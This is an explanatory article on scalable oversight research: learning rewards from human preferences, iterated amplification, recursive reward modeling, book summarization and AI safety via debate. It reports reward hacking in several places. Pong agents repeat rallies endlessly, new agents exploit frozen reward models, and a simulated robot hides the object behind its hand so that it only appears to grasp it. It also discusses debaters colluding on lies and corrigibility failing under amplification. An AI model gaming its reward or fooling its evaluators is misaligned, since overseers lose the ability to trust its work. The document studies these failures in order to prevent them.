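In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, which introduced a way to train agents on human judgments. People compared examples from a small sample of an agent's behavior, and a neural network called the reward model was trained to predict their choices. The reward model then scored everything the agent did, and the agent learned from those scores.

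Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI worked on the project with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but may not be able to demonstrate it. The method also had to work with people without technical training, take little of their time and handle large problems.

### How the training runs

Three processes run at the same time:

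1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a labeler, a person who picks the better clip.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

An untrained robot twitches at random, so the reward model learns only crude distinctions from the first comparisons, such as falling forward rather than backward. As the policy improves, the clips show better attempts, and the reward model learns finer distinctions from the labelers' choices. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on.

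The reward model kept changing while the policy was learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards. They chose A2C for Atari games and TRPO for robots.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The labeler could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Most labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to judge an average pair.

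The contractors' instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in the clips. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was for the middle of its body to move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before labeling it.

The researchers also removed some hints that might have revealed the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. Robot simulations normally stop when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling matters, so the researchers kept the simulations running after a fall.

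### From choices to rewards

A labeler's choice says which clip is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each moment. The reward model produces these numbers. To compare two clips, the system adds up the predicted rewards within each clip, which gives totals R₁ and R₂. It then turns the totals into a probability that the labeler will prefer clip 1:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

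This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The probability that the labeler prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is about 73 percent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. The comparisons therefore can't determine a zero point for the rewards, and the system shifts and rescales them before the policy trains on them.

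Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Formally, it minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred to 1)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the labeler chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses clip 1, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if the labeler chooses clip 2.

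A surprising answer also changes the model more. Training pushes the two totals in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler did not choose, which is 0.27 if the labeler picks the first clip and 0.73 if the labeler picks the second. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in the second clip and lowers those in the first.

A single comparison doesn't show which part of a clip the labeler liked. If the labeler picks a clip in which a robot stumbles and then recovers, either moment could be the reason. But over hundreds of comparisons, clips with recoveries tend to win and those with stumbles tend to lose, so the reward model can learn to score the two separately.

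Labelers also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, totals of 10 and 0 make the first clip almost certain to win, so if a labeler picks the second by mistake, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The 73 percent in the example becomes 71 percent. No prediction can go above 95 percent, so the same mistake now produces a loss of only about 3.

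The model can't easily learn how much better one outcome is than another, because a labeler who compares a gain of 10 points with a gain of 11 gives the same answer as one who compares 10 with 100. The model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that involve rewards in between.

### Choosing which clips to show

If labelers can judge only a few thousand pairs, it makes sense to show them the most informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They rescaled the three models' outputs and averaged them to get the agent's reward.

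To choose which pairs to show the labelers, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and had all three models predict the winner of each. It then picked the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A labeler's answer will probably be more informative when the models give a clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning than when they give it 90, 91 and 89 percent.

Choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most didn't work reliably, and some tasks went better when the researchers chose pairs at random. Disagreement between three models is only a rough guide to what the system still has to learn, and the pairs with the most disagreement may just be unusual.

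### What the method took from earlier work

Researchers had been training agents on human feedback for years. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a trainer watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent, called TAMER, learns to predict these signals and takes the action it predicts will get the most approval. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while most learning algorithms of the time needed a hundred games or more to make any progress. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program.

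TAMER uses only immediate approval, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term effects. Christiano's agents instead maximize predicted reward over a long period, so labelers need to judge only what a clip shows, and the agent has to work out how to reach the situations they like. This makes the labeler's job easier but gives the agent more room to find strategies that no labeler has seen.

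A French group had developed the idea of asking for comparisons instead of scores. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tested it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. They were interested in robot swarms, where an expert can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can still say which result looks better.

In *APRIL*, the next system by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), the expert ranks each new run against the best one so far. They tried it on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, it did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration. But the expert in these tests was a computer program, and the system assumed that a run's value was a weighted sum of the time the agent spent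 in each kind of situation.

Two years later the same group allowed for mistakes by the user. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, assumed that people are most likely to err when two behaviors are almost equally good. They pointed out that this makes the end of training difficult, since by then every option is good.

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had also used short clips and chosen queries by disagreement, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They thought a person would find a short clip easier to judge than a whole run. On the same hill-climbing task, 50 carefully chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The best results there came from a slower method than disagreement, one that predicts how much each answer would change the system's estimates. Their expert was also a program, and both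 clips in a pair had to start from the same position.

Most parts of the method therefore existed before 2017, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks, on Atari games seen as raw pixels and on robots with many joints, using feedback from real people. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times as much human time, because each clip was so short.

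Other researchers were heading the same way. Three months later, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the TAMER approach to deep networks.

### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward, and others on "synthetic" labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

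On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually leads to success, which gives an agent more guidance along the way.

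People sometimes gave useful guidance that the true reward lacked. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. Labelers had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The original reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

These results are less solid than they may look in the graphs. For the robot tasks, each curve for synthetic feedback averages five runs, but each curve for human feedback shows only one. Reinforcement learning results can vary by luck, so a small gap between the two curves means little. One of the researchers also labeled two of the eight tasks because time was short.

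### Atari games

The Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Human labels did about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. Labelers made mistakes, and contractors working on the same run sometimes disagreed. They also labeled at an uneven rate, so some stages of training received many labels and others few.

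In Enduro, a driving game, the player earns points by overtaking other cars. An agent that acts at random seldom overtakes any, so the A3C algorithm learns little even from the true score. Human labelers rewarded any progress toward the car in front, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. In DeepMind's post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the result superhuman.

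With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colors. Christiano and colleagues thought that one or two seconds of the game might be too confusing to judge. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually played nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method could learn the game when the labels were reliable.

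In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. With synthetic labels, the agent scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels, well short of what it could reach when trained on the true score. In their post, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout, a harsher assessment than the paper's.

### The cost of human judgment

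In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.55 percent of a 50-million-step run. Labeling them took around five hours, whereas judging every step would have taken years.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little, because computing already cost nearly as much as labeling.

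This was a strong answer to researchers who thought human feedback would always be too expensive. But the estimate depends on judgments that a person paid the minimum wage can make in under four seconds. If each comparison took an expert an hour, the same 5,000 labels would take 5,000 hours.

### A backflip, and other goals without a score

The method was meant to teach behaviors that nobody had written a reward for. The best-known example is the backflip learned by Hopper, a simulated robot. One of the researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip backward, land upright and repeat the flip. According to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, Hopper practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, of which the person watched well under an hour.

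The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended mostly on height, with small terms for two other measurements. It produced a backflip, but one that looked much less elegant than the flip learned from human choices.

A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly level with them for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. Enduro's own score rewards overtaking, so this example shows most clearly that the agent was following the labelers.

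The researchers supplied the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, and they could show only videos as evidence. Researchers can measure how well human feedback works only on tasks that have a true score, where they don't need the feedback. For other tasks, somebody has to look at the behavior and decide whether it is good.

A reward model represents human preferences as a single function, although preferences change over time and differ from person to person. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this matters more when the method is applied to language than to control tasks, which usually have a clear notion of success. Most labelers want roughly the same thing from a backflip, so the 2017 experiments hardly tested the assumption that one function can represent everyone's preferences.

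### What happened when the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used synthetic labels for these tests, so human error did not affect the results.

One test trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had already limited every reward to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. The researchers also preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

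Another test used single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and performance fell. A clip was more informative than a single frame, but less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in step with clip length.

In the most important test, researchers collected all the labels at the start of training (offline) instead of continuing to collect them as the policy changed (online). Offline collection worked badly and sometimes produced bizarre behavior. In the tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, repeating the same rally apparently forever.

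The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player misses almost every ball. Its clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones, so the reward model learns that missing is bad but has few examples from which to learn that scoring is good. An agent that never misses then earns a high predicted reward and has no incentive to finish the rally.

Leike and colleagues gave a related explanation in DeepMind's post. Once the feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has labeled, and the reward model must estimate their value. If it overestimates the value of a situation, the agent will learn to seek that situation out. The Pong agent exploited a reward that a network had learned from correct labels, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had exploited a score that a game designer wrote.

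Online collection can correct this kind of error. If the agent starts playing endless rallies, the rallies soon appear in the clips, and labelers can choose clips that show a winning shot instead. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

### Adding demonstrations

The 2017 method had trouble with games in which random play almost never achieves anything. If every clip shows the agent wandering around an empty room, the labeler has nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey information slowly, since a person can give only a few hundred bits an hour.

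A second team from DeepMind and OpenAI, including Leike, Legg, Irving and Amodei, tried to solve both problems by showing the agent how to play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used existing recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari titles, with three to nine games of each. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. It then trained on a reward model as before, with up to 6,800 comparisons, while keeping the expert's moves in its memory as examples. In some experiments the system created extra labels without human input by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

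Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents became better than human players at two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They helped most in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration, where agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. But in Montezuma's Revenge the agent still scored only about 3,000 points with the extra labels, while the expert's recorded games averaged 33,220.

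Ibarz and colleagues also switched from a policy gradient method to DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action. Without demonstrations, and with synthetic labels in both cases, the approximate scores were:

| Game | 2017 method (A3C, 5,500 labels) | 2018 method (DQN, 6,800 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
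| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

These differences are too large and uneven to come from the extra labels, so some of the 2017 successes and failures probably depended more on the learning algorithm than on human feedback. Enduro is the clearest case, since DQN learned it from synthetic labels without human guidance.

Ibarz and colleagues also found that human labels worked better than synthetic ones in only one game, BeamRider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeler punished the character's deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

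The labelers also gave wrong answers in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. The formula had assumed that about 10 percent of answers would be random, which makes about 5 percent wrong because half of random answers are right by chance. Errors at this rate had little effect in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where few clips contain any reward and each correct label matters more.

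### Exploiting a finished reward model

The Pong agents had trained only on labels from the start of training. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model would be safe to use after it had received labels throughout a successful run. They froze the best reward model for each game so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model had learned alongside it, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's predictions kept rising as the agent trained while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model scored highly but that earned little in the game.

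The reward model's 6,800 labels covered situations the first agent had reached. A new agent learns along a different path and may encounter errors in the reward model that the first one never found. One source of such errors was timing, since a reward model can give the right total over a long stretch of play but place the reward at slightly the wrong moments. An agent can then learn to repeat those moments.

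Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When new labels kept arriving during training, performance sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially if many labels were wrong, but it then recovered. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop was an effective way to prevent reward hacking in Atari. The evidence supports this for Atari, where a labeler who knows the game can usually recognize a useless trick within two seconds.

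### The hand that seemed to grasp

Collecting new labels doesn't help if the behavior also fools the labeler. In its June 2017 post, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while labelers watched through a single camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The frozen reward models had failed because they predicted human choices badly in unfamiliar situations. Here the reward model may have predicted them very well, because people did prefer those clips. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. The robot didn't need to intend any deception, since hiding the object was probably easier to learn than gripping it and earned the same approval.

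The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped labelers judge how far away the hand was. This worked because the researchers already knew the grasp was fake and understood why people had missed it. It is harder to find a similar aid for labelers comparing two long legal arguments or two plans for a city's transport. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm performs only as well as the labeler's sense of what looks correct, and that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback.

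## Iterated amplification: building hard answers from easy ones

Christiano gave 80,000 Hours an example of work that people can't judge. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them.

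*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on such tasks. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the same answer alone.

One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgments, but those may be poor. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each result takes about ten years. Training it on a quick substitute, such as user satisfaction, could lead to reward hacking.

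### One round of training

A round of amplification goes like this:

1. A question arrives, such as which transit design is better.
2. A person asks a subquestion that would help, such as which design costs less.
3. A copy of the current model answers it.
4. The person reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
5. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
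6. The model trains to give that final answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to answer those. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and the model learns the harder answers too. At each stage, the person working with several copies of the model should do a little better than one copy alone, so the model can learn from their combined answers.

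OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), set out two assumptions. People must be able to split a task into clearly smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone defending a computer network could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two. One of the smallest parts might be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

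If each question splits into three for ten levels, the answer at the top depends on 3¹⁰, or 59,049, small judgments. Nobody has to make all of those judgments each time, because the model has already learned to answer questions one level down. If training goes well, the model approximates what an enormous team of people would have answered, though it may find a faster way to the same answer than following the team's steps.

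Even so, a person would have to split many questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, H′, to imitate the person (H) by predicting which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. H′ then produced the main model's training data. The person still had to handle some questions throughout training, because the model's answers kept changing and H′ had to learn how the person would respond to them.

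### Expert Iteration without a score

The method closely resembles Expert Iteration, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations finds better ones. The network trains to match the moves the search finds, which makes the next search better. In amplification, a person asking questions takes the place of the search.

But Go has rules that decide who won, so a bad habit eventually leads to losses. Amplification has no outside score, so the person defines a good transit system only through how they split the question and weigh the answers, including value judgments such as how much risk to accept. People can therefore use the method where nobody can write a reward function, but they can't rely on a score to reveal mistakes.

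### A worked example

One of the experimental tasks used permutations. A permutation sends each member of a set to a member of the same set, and no two members go to the same place. This one, on the numbers 1 to 10, forms a single loop:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9 → 5 → 10 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 1

Suppose the question is where 1 ends up after eight steps. Writing σ for one step, the rule for splitting it is:

σ⁸(1) = σ⁴(σ⁴(1))

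The first subquestion is where 1 goes after four steps, and the model answers 9. The second is where 9 goes after four steps, and the model answers 8. This is the final answer, and the model is trained to produce it without the intermediate questions.

The model learned to take four steps in the same way, from two moves of two steps each (1 to 7, then 7 to 9). The splitter can work out moves of two or three steps on its own by looking up single steps. An odd number of steps, such as nine, takes one extra lookup at the end. In the experiments, the questions went up to 63 steps on sets of up to 64 members, so the model had five levels to learn: 2–3 steps, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

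If the model wrongly answers the first subquestion with 5, the next subquestion starts from 5 and leads to 6. The model then trains on 6 as if it were correct, because the method never checks the final answer.

### Five tasks and no people

Christiano and colleagues tested five such tasks:

| Task | Question | How it splits | Calls to the splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item go after many steps? | Two moves of half the length | 7,000 |
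| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Find the values of the other variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point closer to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the way and ask again from there | 24,000 |
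| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern, such as 0??1??? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table because the second network quickly learned how to split the questions.

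In these experiments, a short hand-written program split the questions, always correctly. No people took part, and the tasks involved no natural language. A network can learn such a fixed rule from a few thousand examples, but learning how a person would break up a question about transit might take far more, and Christiano and colleagues expected it to. The results show that training can be stable when the model learns from its own improving answers, but they aren't evidence that people can split hard questions.

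### Can people split hard questions?

In a 2018 post, *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He began with his own list of possible fatal flaws. One was that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split safely. A commenter suggested creative insight as an example. Someone may think of a solution after months of work but be unable to describe the steps that led to it.

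Christiano and colleagues argued that the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them do only 10 percent better than one, the model still has something to learn. They can work one after another, so a task that can't run in parallel may still be suitable. They also don't have to manage office politics or conflicting interests. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite all these problems.

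This is a good argument that amplification can get started. But the improvement also has to continue for many rounds, and a model that gains 10 percent in each of the early rounds may stop improving when it reaches the part of the problem that nobody can split into easier parts.

### Do errors grow with depth?

In the permutation task, suppose the model gets four-step questions right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. An eight-step answer needs two correct subanswers, so it is right about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to 81 percent for 16 steps and 66 percent for 32.

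The experiments avoided this decline because the model kept practicing the easier questions until it almost never missed them. It could reach that accuracy because the splitter made no mistakes in dividing questions or looking up single steps. People judging one part of a transit plan can make mistakes.

Training several models and comparing their answers might catch some errors, as might training a model to look for them. Both methods work best when errors are random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a recent paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argues that errors on many research tasks are not random. On plans to have AI agents do alignment research, it argues that much of the work has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed, so the results will contain undetected errors. Comparing answers from more copies of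 a model won't reveal a mistake that every copy learned from people.

### Does the result stay aligned?

Christiano hoped that if the model's goal at one stage was to help people, a person working with several copies of it would produce a helpful model at the next. But a system built from well-behaved parts can still behave badly. A thousand kind people could run a computer program by hand, each following a few simple instructions, without any of them knowing what the program does. Christiano accepted this and planned to start with weak agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful, then combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing harmful goals.

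Christiano awarded $3,000 of the prize to Eric Langlois for a related objection. He had hoped that a group in which each member sees only a small piece of the input would be harder to manipulate than one person who reads everything. Langlois argued that any such group able to answer general questions can probably also carry out almost any computation. A malicious input could then make the whole group do something harmful, even though each piece looks innocent. Showing each member less may even make the attack harder to notice.

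The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about whether a system can learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is, roughly, a willingness to let people correct or stop the system. Christiano was relying on it to keep small errors from becoming catastrophic. *Prize for probable problems* lists several ways it could fail, including that amplification might not preserve corrigibility. The 2018 experiments couldn't test this because a program that computes permutations has no values.

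### Recursive reward modeling

A month after OpenAI's announcement, DeepMind published a method closely related to amplification. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a series of agents. People train the first agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, and so on.

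One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel means reading all of it, which is far too slow for training. But other agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and most educated people could judge whether those agents had done their jobs well. The labeler would use these reports to score the novel.

Leike and colleagues described the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses a reward model instead of supervised learning. Like the 2017 method, it assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. But checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, so they suggested also requiring an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. The list of things to check must also be complete. If nobody asks about the novel's pacing, for instance, training may push it in any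 direction. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger ones in the next.

Both methods resemble debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed that May. The main difference is that in amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate, one of the debaters does. Christiano later thought that both amplification and debate needed far larger models than OpenAI had in 2018.

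### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI's first large test in natural language came in September 2021 with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to summarize entire novels. Christiano and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI by then, managed the team.

Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into passages, about 200 for an average book, and the model summarized each one. It then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept summarizing the results until one summary covered the whole book.

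Labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries the model had written. As in 2017, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the summarizer was trained to score well on it. At every level, labelers judged a summary only against the text directly below it. This made each judgment more than 50 times faster than reading the book and writing a summary of it. But a labeler at an upper level could not tell when a lower summary was wrong.

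For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15 percent received a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

The summaries often read like lists of events. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his youth in Hawaii, while the best one from the reinforcement learning model begins with his election in 2008. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model had only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Splitting up a book also makes it hard to recognize a clue that matters only 200 pages later, or a resentment that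 builds through details too small for any chapter summary.

Errors grew with depth, as critics of amplification had feared. Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level. Training on the upper levels didn't help much, since models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on all of it. One likely reason is that the lower summaries were poor, and labelers agreed less often when working from confusing text. The last large model trained on all levels was worse than the one before, and the team could not explain why.

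The study was only a partial test of amplification. A fixed rule split the task, so the model never learned which questions to ask. Wu and colleagues also left out the step in which a model learns to give the top-level answer directly, because no model they had could read a whole book. But they showed that people can train a model on a task they don't have time to judge as a whole, which the 2018 experiments had not attempted.

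### Splitting questions for human judges

Researchers are still developing the idea. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that breaks a large task into a tree of small choices, so that non-experts can direct it by selecting or ranking options. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes having specialists rule out wrong answers in their own areas.

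Two studies from 2026 tested whether splitting a question helps people judge it, but neither trained a model on the results. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts the model was unsure of, and the model combined the answers.

Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for people working unaided on questions about long texts, and 10 points higher on questions that required looking up facts. It was 42 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. The experiment used only 191 questions from eight datasets, so the individual figures are rough.

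Splitting questions into subquestions made no difference on three datasets about detecting deception. The model had divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. Given a chat about gardening, it produced subquestions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the chat was behaving suspiciously. This matters for amplification because a model that splits the question also decides what people consider.

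In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an overlapping team (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by having the model explain how each part related to the overall question. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them about safety. Splitting questions into parts raised accuracy slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. But on questions that the assisting model, Google's Gemini, got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

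The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for part of the drop. But people had little chance to catch the model's errors. On one dataset, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the parts, and in most sessions it left none blank.

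## Debate: two agents argue before a human judge

In amplification, the person or the model has to think of the right subquestions. If neither asks about a flaw, it stays in the answer. In May 2018, *AI Safety via Debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having an opponent look for flaws. Two AI agents argue about a question, and a person judges which of them gave the most true, useful information.

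In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how he arrived at the idea. He had imagined training one network to answer questions, another to explain the answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on, which seemed ridiculously complicated. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how strong a system could become at a two-player game. Irving realized that a network looking for flaws in an answer and another looking for flaws in those criticisms are also playing a two-player game.

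### The rules

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each agent better at winning.

This kind of payoff makes the game zero-sum. A win might earn 1 point and a loss −1, so neither agent gains by overlooking the other's mistakes. Irving and his co-authors considered rewarding both agents when both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty that a program can check, so the agents could tell matching lies and both collect the reward.

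One network can play both sides, which keeps the opponents evenly matched. People don't have time to judge every debate, so the team planned to train a reward model on human verdicts, as in the 2017 experiments. After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer and skip the debate, because an agent trained against an opponent should open with an answer it can defend.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors thought experiments would have to test this. They hoped that, if the claim was true, honesty would be the best strategy for both agents, so neither could win more often by switching to lies. They also hoped that ordinary training would find this strategy, and that the agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

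### One line of argument out of many

Suppose the judge asks where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The debate continues until one agent doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It can't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's answer and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply.

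The agents never mention Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice should lose if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If Hawaii is the best choice, she should have opened with it.

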